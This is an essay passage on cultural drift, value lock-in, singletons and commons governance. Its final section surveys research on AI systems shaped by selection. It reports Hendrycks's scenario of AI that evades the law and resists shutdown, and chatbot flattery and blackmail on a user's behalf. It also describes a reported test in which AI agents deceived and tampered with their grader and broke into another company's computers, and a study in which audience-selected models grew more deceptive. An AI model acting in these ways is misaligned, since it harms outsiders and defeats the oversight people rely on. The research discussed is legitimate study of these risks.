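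Together these studies support Montesquieu over Hirsch, at least on fairness toward strangers. They provide much less evidence about what worried Hirsch, a society that already has markets everywhere and extends them to friendship, care and politics. The encouraging result from Greenland may also have a downside. A person who treats strangers and neighbours alike is a better trading partner, but someone who relies on neighbours in a bad winter may prefer neighbours who favour each other over strangers.

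## Value drift and cultural change

Surveys and games can show that a community's values have changed, but they rarely show why. A community might give up duelling, for example, through persuasion, selection or drift. In persuasion, someone convinces people that a pistol shot proves nothing about who was right. In selection, families that duel lose so many sons that more peaceful families replace them. In drift, duelling goes out of fashion, as wigs did, even though nobody has heard an argument against it or gains by stopping.

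Of persuasion, selection and drift, only persuasion is plainly progress by the standards of the people whose values change, because they can say what they understand now that they didn't before. They can still be wrong, since bad arguments also persuade people. Selection and drift may also lead to better values, but neither requires anyone to have a reason to think those values better. Price's equation can't separate persuasion from drift because it counts both as transmission.

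### How a small loss adds up

Suppose everyone holds some value, and 1% of its holders abandon it each generation. If nobody takes it up again, about 37% of people (0.99¹⁰⁰) will still hold it after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, and that share will keep falling toward zero.

If 0.5% of the people without the value also adopt it in each generation, the share is still about 48% after 100 generations and eventually settles at one third. At that point, in a population of 3,000, ten of the 1,000 holders abandon the value in each generation and ten of the 2,000 others adopt it. Bostrom made the same point about his eudaemonic agents, who can keep their numbers only if gains match losses.

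A value could also gain holders through selection. If nobody returns to the value but its holders raise 2% more children than others, their share settles at 49%. If they raise only 1% more, the value disappears. So a value can die out even when hardly anyone rejects it and selection slightly favours it.

### Better reasons or a different economy

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that persuasion can widen people's concern for others. He accepted that this concern began with relatives and partners, as Hamilton's work on kinship suggests. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to each other, and "because it benefits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they need reasons that an impartial listener could accept. Someone who admits that his own interests count no more than his neighbour's will find it hard to explain why a foreigner's should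 count for less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who start may go further than they intended.

The argument persuades people who already want to justify themselves impartially. A man who says "they are not my people" is partial but doesn't contradict himself. The circle of moral concern has also shrunk in some respects. Many societies recognised serious duties to gods and dead ancestors that most modern Europeans no longer recognise. Whether that is progress depends on whether gods and the dead have interests.

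In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that values have become more liberal over the centuries in so many places because liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually finding this out. He was replying to sceptics who say that genes and culture shape our moral beliefs by processes that have nothing to do with moral truth, and he argued that they cannot explain the trend. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), answered that the historical record better fits the view that there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers who hold this view can explain more of the record than Huemer allowed.

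One problem is that countries do not form their values independently. The Allies, who won the Second World War through industrial and military strength rather than persuasion, strongly influenced the post-war constitutions of West Germany and Japan. The convergence is also incomplete. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression.

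The historian Ian Morris argued instead, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that each way of getting energy favours its own values. Foragers move often and can store little, so they resent anyone who claims more than the rest. Farming states depended on rulers, landlords and often forced labour, and most people in them came to regard inequality as natural. Industrial economies do best with educated workers who can change jobs and buy things, which favours equality before the law and between the sexes. In Morris's phrase, "each age gets the thought it needs". If he is right, liberal values are no more correct than those of a medieval village, and they may not outlast the economy that favours them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected, in a reply printed in the same book, that values could hardly support an economy in this way if the people who held them saw them as Morris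 does.

The end of the British slave trade is a useful test because it was costly. The historian Seymour Drescher argued that the trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it in 1807, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign to suppress the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. Morris's theory can explain why an industrial country could do without slaves, but it doesn't so easily explain why Britain paid that much to stop other countries from trading in them. In the United States, persuasion failed, and the slave states held on until the more industrial North defeated them, which looks more like selection. Persuasion and selection probably each explain some changes, but nobody has shown how much of the liberal trend is due to each.

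### Hanson on a culture that nothing tests

Hanson worries about changes that neither good reasons nor selection may have guided. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, a short statement of his case from October 2026, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, which needs variety, selection, and surroundings that don't change too fast. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent wars, epidemics and famines. They have since merged into a hundred or so national cultures and then into a few world cultures, which are so rich, healthy and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy took about a thousand years to double in the peasant era and now doubles every twenty years.

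Hanson thinks business practice is still improving rather than drifting, because a firm can try a new way of paying its staff and go bankrupt if it fails. But a couple cannot decide on their own what their society will admire, or at what age it will expect people to marry, and their neighbours may punish them for trying. Norms of this kind vary only between large groups, and few large groups are left. Modern societies also give their highest honours to activists who change people's values, and Hanson sees little reason to expect such changes to help a culture last. In *Cultural Scope*, he adds that worldwide culture now determines fewer aspects of life than peasant cultures did, so its drift is probably less severe.

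Hanson uses the word "drift" more broadly than it is used above, to mean any change that does not follow adaptive pressures, including change brought about by persuasion. If the abolitionists won purely because they had the better argument, their victory was drift in this sense, unless it also helped their societies to survive.

Hanson thinks his account fills a gap in Hayek's. Hayek trusted inherited rules because cultural evolution had produced them, but it also produced the modern enthusiasm for socialism, which Hayek called a mistake. *More Fatal Conceits* suggests that Hayek was really relying on economics, and that he needed a reason to trust recent changes less than older ones. Hanson's reason is that selection has weakened, so recent changes are untested. But old rules also become less trustworthy when surroundings change fast, as Campbell's warning about past adaptations implies.

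### What falling birth rates show

Hanson's clearest example is the decline in births. He writes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* that healthy species do not dwindle in times of peace and plenty, and he considers two explanations for the decline. One is that old habits misfire in new conditions. His examples include contraception, the pursuit of status through long educations, and pensions that replace children's support in old age. The other explanation is that cultural evolution has become too weak to correct such misfires. Hanson asked five AI language models how much faster it would correct them if it were as strong as it once was. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a misfire that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. This estimate is a guess, and the claim that culture is "broken" needs better evidence.

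It is not certain that values have changed. Fertility is below replacement in nearly every OECD country, and at or below one child per woman in South Korea, Singapore and China. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) concludes that the likely cause is a mixture of changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure, which has made parenthood less central to people's lives. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, puts more weight on costs. He and Patrick Norrick estimate that modern life has made it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third, and they find the decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. If costs explain most of the decline, people may want much the same things as their grandparents did but face different costs.

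Hanson expects world population to start falling in about thirty years, while the United Nations projects a peak in the 2080s. He expects insular, very fertile religious groups, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), to replace the dominant culture after the decline begins. Both groups have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would number 13 billion in 300 years.

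Few trends last that long. A community that doubles each twenty-year generation while keeping 85% of its children would stop growing if it kept only about 42%. Its children may also find it harder to stay apart from the rest of society once the community makes up half the country. Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, whose numbers also doubled about every twenty years for three centuries. But Christianity grew largely by converting adults, and the Amish gain very few members that way.

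Hanson also predicts that innovation will nearly stop. His prediction relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas come from people. If the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year forever, all future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's rate. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a commentary by someone who interviewed Hanson, Jones says that his results "are not a forecast". The commentary also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think that universities and similar institutions have made discovery less dependent on the number of people. Hanson makes an exception for cheap human-level AI, which could do the missing people's work, but he doubts that it will come in time. The commentary calls this doubt quite pessimistic given recent progress.

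### Whose problem is it?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, written after a talk Hanson gave in 2024, points out that if the forecast is right and the Amish become dominant, selection will be working as it normally does. Hanson asks his listeners to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears are losses only to people who hold certain values. *Four Culture Fixes* lists democracy, pacifism, gender equality, sexual freedom, legal due process and open inquiry among those losses. Someone who values these things could simply say that people who share their values are having too few children.

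Hanson answers that a culture must be fit to keep anything else it values, since values last only if the culture that holds them does. This is a good answer to anyone who wants democracy to exist in a thousand years, and it does not make fitness the standard of what is good. But it gives no reason to prefer a culture that has dropped democracy in becoming fitter. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that this is close to circular, because on Hanson's account the wish to protect treasured values from selection is part of what makes the culture unfit.

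Most people also don't care about fitness in itself. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* considers a case in which people's children move from biological bodies to silicon. If the parents wouldn't think almost everything of value had been lost, they love their children and not their children's genes. A low birth rate may still be bad for other reasons, for instance because many people have fewer children than they wanted.

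The strong selection whose loss Hanson regrets also consisted largely of famine, plague and war. Prosperity may have allowed people to adopt decent norms that their ancestors were too poor to keep, much as Alexander said of art and love. Cultures can also lose ground without their members dying. People emigrate, copy their neighbours or vote for different laws, and nearly all Soviet citizens survived the end of the Soviet system in 1991. Hanson regards differences in fertility as the main selection pressure left on culture, which seems to underrate these other ways that cultures lose ground.

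### Could competition stop shaping values?

Even if values have always changed in the past, some writers on AI expect competition to stop shaping them if machines can copy themselves exactly. A single system might take over and keep its goals, or many systems might each build successors that share their values perfectly. Christiano's argument about patience supports the second possibility, since agents with any values can compete hard now and enjoy the results later.

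Others reply that copying is not enough, because an exact copy is only as capable as the original. An agent that wants to keep up with its rivals has to design something better and then make sure that the new design shares its values. That check takes time, and as Carlsmith noted, an agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip it. Humans face milder versions of the same choice. Some people give to charity while young because they fear that they will stop wanting to, and some believers avoid books that might weaken their faith, though both precautions can leave them with less wealth or knowledge. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet several of those colonies spread the parent country's language and customs across a continent.

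Values can spread faster when the agents that hold them take less care to preserve them. Suppose that careful agents grow in number by 5% per round and never lose their values, while reckless agents grow by 10% but 3% of their successors end up with different values. The number of agents that keep the reckless agents' values still grows by 6.7% per round (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067), so those values spread faster than the careful agents' do. The careful agents would win only if the losses exceeded about 4.5%. Competition would therefore favour some middle level of fidelity in passing on values, and the successors whose values changed would add new values to the competition.

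Critics reply that very advanced agents could check their successors' values with little effort. A mistake could produce a successor that attacks its maker, so the checks would be worth making even if they took ten times the effort, and an agent that had once learned how to pass on its values could reuse the method. The counterargument is that the checks get harder as the minds involved become more advanced. A superintelligent machine could probably verify the values of a mind like ours in minutes, but its successor would be at least as hard to understand as itself.

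If competition keeps shaping values, nobody can build a machine today and rely on it to serve human wishes through every later redesign. But an AI is also less likely to fill the future with paperclips, because one that insisted on successors with exactly its own goals would fall behind its competitors. Present choices could still matter, since animals still carry many traits their distant ancestors happened to have, even after hundreds of millions of years of competition.

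### Values that never change again

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill fears the opposite outcome, lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compared present values to molten glass, which people can still shape but may soon set. One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty made Confucianism official, and it remained influential for some two thousand years. Lock-in would be disastrous if the values were bad. If people had locked in the values of 1700, for example, they would have kept slavery. Locking in even fairly good values could be a serious loss, because people could no longer be persuaded to adopt better ones.

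Confucianism still changed a great deal, because each generation of officials died and the next one read the texts differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that machines could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI could store its founding minds exactly and consult them whenever anyone disputed what a law meant. It could also keep several copies and compare them. If 1% of holders lose a value in each generation, a single line of holders has about a 37% chance of keeping it for 100 generations. If three copies check each other every generation and correct the odd one out, the value is lost only when at least two fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and its chance of surviving 100 generations rises to about 97%. With more copies the risk becomes tiny, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason.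 *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that such institutions could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

MacAskill developed the case in essays for Forethought, a research organisation he helped found. He adds that a dominant power could suppress its rivals, and that defenders in space might be able to hold the territory they had settled against any attacker.

Both sides accept that machines could preserve a mind exactly, but they disagree about whether a preserved mind could compete. Lock-in becomes much more likely if technology eventually stops improving, because nobody will need new designs and exact copies will be good enough. It also becomes more likely if one power can keep reckless competitors out. The most useful evidence available soon is how hard it is for developers to confirm that a more capable system has the values they intended. If this gets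 easier with each generation, that supports MacAskill, but if it gets steadily harder, competition will probably go on shaping values.

The historical evidence is less clear. The governments that work hardest to control what their subjects believe have not usually been the most powerful, which suggests that preserving values strictly puts a society at a disadvantage. The Amish preserve their values very strictly and their population still doubles every twenty years, but they live in a country that other people defend.

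## Whether selection can be steered, and at what price

American law has also helped the Amish keep their children in the community. In 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Legal decisions like this help determine which ways of life spread. Like Huxley's gardener, who did not have to accept weeds, people may not have to accept whatever selection would otherwise favour if they can change the laws.

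### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom asked what people could do if they foresaw that competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, beings that stay conscious and enjoy activities for their own sake. He did not think greater fitness would justify rivals replacing them, any more than it would justify a plague killing every mammal.

One remedy is to stop harmful variants from arising. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, since an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities or exchange modules, and nobody can predict all the results. Bostrom thought that preventing every dangerous change might require a "fossilized world" in which nobody may experiment or reorganise anything. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead,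 and he saw no ethical way to remove them. He thought narrow bans could still help, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The other remedy is to change what competition rewards. A ban on outsourcing mental work would be wasteful, so Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals each own 100 units of wealth. The rivals reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the eudaemonic agents spend part of their income on enjoyment and grow by 4%. A tax that moves 3 units from the rivals to the eudaemonic agents leaves both with 107, and repeating the tax at the same rate every year keeps their shares equal. The rivals need not disappear, and unconscious robots that own property might even make the eudaemonic agents richer.

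Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents would look after themselves in a free market, though one might expect them to, since governments don't usually tax investment to make people take holidays. He thought that stronger rivals might rob them, their values might change, and each might leave it to others to pay for preserving eudaemonic life, even if all of them would prefer a common fund.

### Rivalry one level up

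Bostrom argued that if a single country introduced such a tax, competition with other countries would undo it. In the example, the taxing country grows by 7% a year. A neighbour that starts with the same 200 units and whose inhabitants reinvest everything grows by 10%, and after 100 years it is about 16 times as rich. The taxing country must then give up its policy or become insignificant. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

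A singleton must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control important matters such as taxation, but it need not be a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counted a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible examples. He also included a moral code whose followers favour each other, if that gave everyone else a reason to adopt it.

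This broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept but less informative. If every arrangement that reliably restrains everybody counts as a singleton, then only a singleton can do so, almost by definition. A more testable question is whether independent parties can restrain each other when nobody can overrule them all.

### Ostrom's fishers and farmers

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by adding another animal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and collected comparable data on 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had their own rules about who could fish and how. Eighteen of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than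 among government-run systems. Later research on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal also found that farmers generally ran them better than officials did.

Ostrom hoped to identify the particular rules that worked, but these differed too much from place to place. She looked instead for broader features that lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles:

- People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
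- The rules suit local conditions, and those who bear more of the costs get more of the benefits.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
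- When the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger organisations.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed about 100 studies that had assessed these principles, and roughly two thirds supported them.

Experiments help explain the pattern. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker had groups of eight students divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that yielded less per token the more they used it. A group did best by putting 36 tokens into the resource. Purely self-interested players would put in 64, which reduces its net yield to about 40% of the maximum. Students who couldn't talk to each other put in even more. Once they could talk face to face, they often kept their promises, although nobody enforced them. Groups that also chose to set up their own fines reached about 90% of the best possible result after paying them.

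Rules from outside worked less well in a similar game that Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues ran with forest users in Colombia. Villagers who faced an official limit and a one-in-16 chance of inspection each round took more from the forest than villagers who had no limit but could talk to each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2009* (2009) likewise reports that people are more likely to break rules that outsiders impose.

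Many groups fail to manage the resources they share. At Bodrum in Turkey, small fishing boats, trawlers and boats serving tourists competed for the same fish, and no organisation included them all. In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers took turns at the best spots but could not keep out new nets, partly because politicians interfered, and the extra nets used up most of the profit. Ostrom warned against any universal remedy, including handing resources over to local people.

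Ostrom's cases show that people can restrain each other without a ruler who makes the rules, but they don't refute Bostrom. A village that limits its catch this year has more fish later, so it ends up richer than a village that overfishes. Bostrom's argument explicitly excludes measures that maximise a group's output and concerns those that reduce it, such as subsidising poets. Ostrom's communities could also keep many outsiders away, often with government support.

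### The Montreal Protocol

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a harder test, because it had to include almost every country, with no authority above them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. As the OECD points out, CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. Each country therefore benefited when others cut their use of CFCs, but had to pay for any cuts it made itself.

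The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed these incentives in two ways. Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. From 1990 they also paid into a fund that helped poorer members switch to substitutes. To see how this works, imagine a country deciding whether to join when n of 100 others already have. Giving up CFCs costs it 10, and it loses 0.2 for each country with which it cannot trade. If it stays out, it loses trade with the members, and if it joins, it loses trade with the outsiders:

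cost of staying out = 0.2n

cost of joining = 10 + 0.2(100 − n)

Joining is cheaper than staying out once more than 75 of the others are members, or from 56 members onwards if the fund pays 8 of the 10. Below that number everyone does better outside, so somebody has to join before it is the cheaper choice. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* concludes that an agreement can begin with a few important partners and expand.

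India behaved much as the example predicts. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how India at first planned to produce more CFCs and refused to join the Montreal Protocol. By 1992 its potential export market was shrinking as other countries joined, and members were offering to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, so it signed.

Every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Consumption of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, which depended on air samples.

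Conditions were also unusually favourable for cutting CFCs. Chemical companies soon found affordable substitutes, and American officials estimated in 1988 that the cuts would benefit the United States many times more than they cost, even if no other country followed. Carbon dioxide comes from a much larger part of the economy than CFCs did. Shortly before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, according to Inside Climate News, India announced that it would double its coal production, and other governments did little about it. The United States has since left the agreement twice.

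The economist Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must make countries both join and comply. He doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate, since blocking trade in everything made with fossil fuel would also hurt the countries imposing the penalty. He recommended separate agreements on individual gases instead. Governments did something like this in 2016, when they extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate.

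### Rivals who would refuse every agreement

The Montreal Protocol's members had something to offer countries outside it, which wanted trade and also benefited from the ozone layer. A being with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume, might also accept a bargain while it needs trading partners. Once it can make everything it needs, its loss from being cut off from trade falls from 0.2 per country to zero. In the formula, it then loses nothing by staying out and 10 by joining, however many others have joined. A payment could persuade it to join only if it valued the payment more than the growth it would give up.

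Carlsmith therefore thinks the usual answer to such rivals is to ban their creation or stop them from growing strong. This might mean limits on reproduction, space settlement, military power or new technology. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He also doubts that such control is feasible, because selection acts at many levels at once and whoever is in charge would have to foresee conflicts within their own system.

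A listener suggested that people could tolerate all values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the task easier if few other values had a similar advantage. So the treaties and villages count against the claim that all competition needs a ruler. They are much less reassuring about a strong rival that wants nothing from anyone, and Bostrom's argument for a singleton is most persuasive in that case.

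### What a ruler without rivals would need to know

Bostrom's tax requires somebody to decide which minds live worthwhile lives and how much support they need. In the example, a tax of 2 units instead of 3 would let the rivals slowly pull ahead, and the right figure would change with every new technology. Hayek's objection to central planning applies here, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know only their own circumstances. Goodhart's law also applies, because if the singleton subsidised minds that report enjoying themselves, selection would favour minds that report enjoyment, whether or not they felt any.

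In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that governments should cultivate growth as a gardener does, by providing suitable conditions, and not try to shape the result as a craftsman does. A tax on some ways of life is closer to gardening than Huxley's imaginary administrator choosing who may have children. A ban on one recognisable danger requires even less knowledge, so Hayek's objection is weaker against narrow limits than against a plan for all of evolution.

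### Stagnation

Even a well-designed singleton might deteriorate. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson notes that large computer programs and legal systems tend to become too tangled to change easily. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. Programmers eventually replace an old program with a new one, but a world government would have no successor ready to replace it. Hanson presents this as a question, and his examples are mixed. Old firms don't seem to go out of business more often than young ones, and life as a whole has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

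The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that a world government might weaken the pressure that competition for businesses and skilled workers puts on governments to adopt good policies. Bostrom himself noted that people can now leave a badly run country, copy a better one or wait for a more successful neighbour to overtake it, and that a bad singleton would remove these safeguards.

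Hanson also worries about competent government. He argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that past governments were too weak to run most of life, which left room for competition and for cultures to evolve. Under futarchy, a system he invented, people vote on goals and betting markets help choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he fears that a world futarchy told to preserve itself and please its residents might block every rival while humanity gradually died out in comfort. Yet he can think of no more promising cure for cultural drift than futarchy with a better goal, so he seems to object less to steering than to the goals that those in charge would pursue.

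### Tyranny, and the control one actually gets

Carlsmith warns against comparing unlimited competition with one's favourite form of control, because trying to create that form may instead produce a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that suppresses newcomers as guilds and monopolies have done. Suppose that the ideal version of control is worth 100, unlimited competition 40, and a failed attempt at control 0. Control is then the better choice only if the chance of getting the ideal version is above 40%. If failure means a tyranny worth −100, the chance has to be above 70%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the choice depends on how bad failed control would be as well as how good the ideal would be.

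Another listener said that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they place particular limits on markets, and Carlsmith replied that he was not departing far from that. Democracies can repeal a limit that turns out badly, but a singleton might be harder to correct. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control could make one permanent. He accepted that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a lasting global tyranny, and he left open what people should promote now. He also suggested that a good singleton could contain a variety of societies, so that people could still compare them and learn from their mistakes, but it would have no rivals to make it do so.

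## What follows for AI systems shaped by selection and competition

AI developers are in much the same position as Huxley's gardener, because they decide which systems to copy, improve or withdraw, and so which traits spread. But they also compete with each other, and a developer who keeps only the gentlest systems may lose customers to one who doesn't. Researchers disagree about what kind of AI systems this combination of deliberate selection and competition will produce.

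### Hendrycks: selection for selfish traits

The current debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces may give natural selection a dominant part in shaping AI, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. In his view, even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

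In his illustration, companies give AI systems goals such as planning an advertising campaign, along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less careful company changes this rule to "don't get caught breaking the law", and its system then does better whenever it can profit from breaking the law unnoticed. Firms stop checking their systems' work after months without a mistake, because checking costs money, and they copy whatever works for their rivals. Systems that make themselves hard to switch off last longer, even though nobody in the story wants a selfish machine.

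*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense. A system that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, even if it only did what they asked.

How strongly selection favours the lawbreaking system depends partly on the law. Suppose breaking a rule earns 10, the chance of getting caught is 5% and the fine is 100. The expected fine is 5, so breaking the rule pays. It would stop paying if the fine rose above 200 or the chance of getting caught rose above 10%. People still set the fine and the chance of getting caught, and Hendrycks's critics rely on this.

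### Boudry and Friederich: domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but argue that dogs meet them too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or refuse to breed from them, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection to include deliberate breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody does the choosing.

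Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal machines just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs. But they doubt that market competition will make developers breed selfish machines by accident. Flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed to provide them. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its engineers don't fully understand it, but they point out that plant breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics. The breeders still chose what to grow, even though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.

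The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system that deceives outsiders on a customer's behalf harms those outsiders and may please the customer.

A more serious difficulty is that control over reproduction protects people only if they select for the right thing and notice the side effects in time. People completely controlled the reproduction of Muir's hens, yet breeding from those that laid the most eggs produced birds that killed their cage-mates.

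A machine might also hide its side effects. If it understood how people were selecting, it could behave well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine that planned this would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also think designers would probably notice selfishness building up over many generations. The first answer is fair, but an unwanted trait could also arise as a by-product of selecting for something else, as it did in the hens. If that trait is skill at passing tests, designers may be slow to notice it.

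Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would "go feral" like escaped farm animals. Blind selection could then produce the selfish and domineering machines that Hendrycks fears, which would gravely endanger human societies. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a shorter account for general readers, describes how their views converged. Boudry now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously than he did, and Friederich worries less about selfish machines but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

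### Selected to please

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the Brussels systems theorist Francis Heylighen makes a stronger case against expecting AI to be selfish. Living things have to find food and repair themselves, so evolution gave them drives to do so. An AI system has no such drives, because technicians keep its power on. Heylighen argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. He worries instead about flattery, because a chatbot that tries to please may encourage a user's delusions, and he cites cases of psychosis and suicide. A system may also harm other people while helping its user, for example by looking for material to blackmail a boss who is about to fire the user.

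Heylighen expects training and built-in restrictions to deal with most of this, because language models absorb ordinary human values from the texts they learn from. He thinks these texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and court reports often describe such plans.

A recent incident also counts against his confidence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents spent much of their effort working out how their grading system worked, deceiving it or interfering with it. About 700 also took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Pursuit of a good grade could explain this behavior, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect, without any drive for self-preservation.

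El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience does the selecting. They gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, three tasks: selling electronic goods, campaigning for political candidates, and writing social media posts about the news. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought of the messages.

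The table gives results for the second version. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests against the untrained model. A message counts as deceptive if it misrepresents a product or, in the other two jobs, contains disinformation. Another language model did the judging, and El and Zou checked its accuracy with human evaluators.

| Job and model | Contests won | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
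|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both versions of the training, bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either version of the training.

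The increases were mostly small. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, about three more posts in every hundred. El and Zou checked only one of the gains in popularity with real people, and it carried over. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

It is less clear that the models won by deceiving. With the simpler training, Qwen won only 50.1% of its sales contests, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the deception may come from the training process, which one could test by training a model on messages picked at random. The simulated customers also never received the product, so they could not punish a false claim by shopping elsewhere next time. The experiment is therefore a better guide to elections and one-off purchases than to businesses that depend on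 regular customers. Still, selecting for what an audience liked usually made the models somewhat less honest, even though people controlled them completely.

### Cooperation among AI agents

Selection can also make AI agents more generous to each other. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which one player gives away money and the recipient gets twice the amount. Players had some information about how their partners had treated others. After each generation the richest half survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much richer than groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

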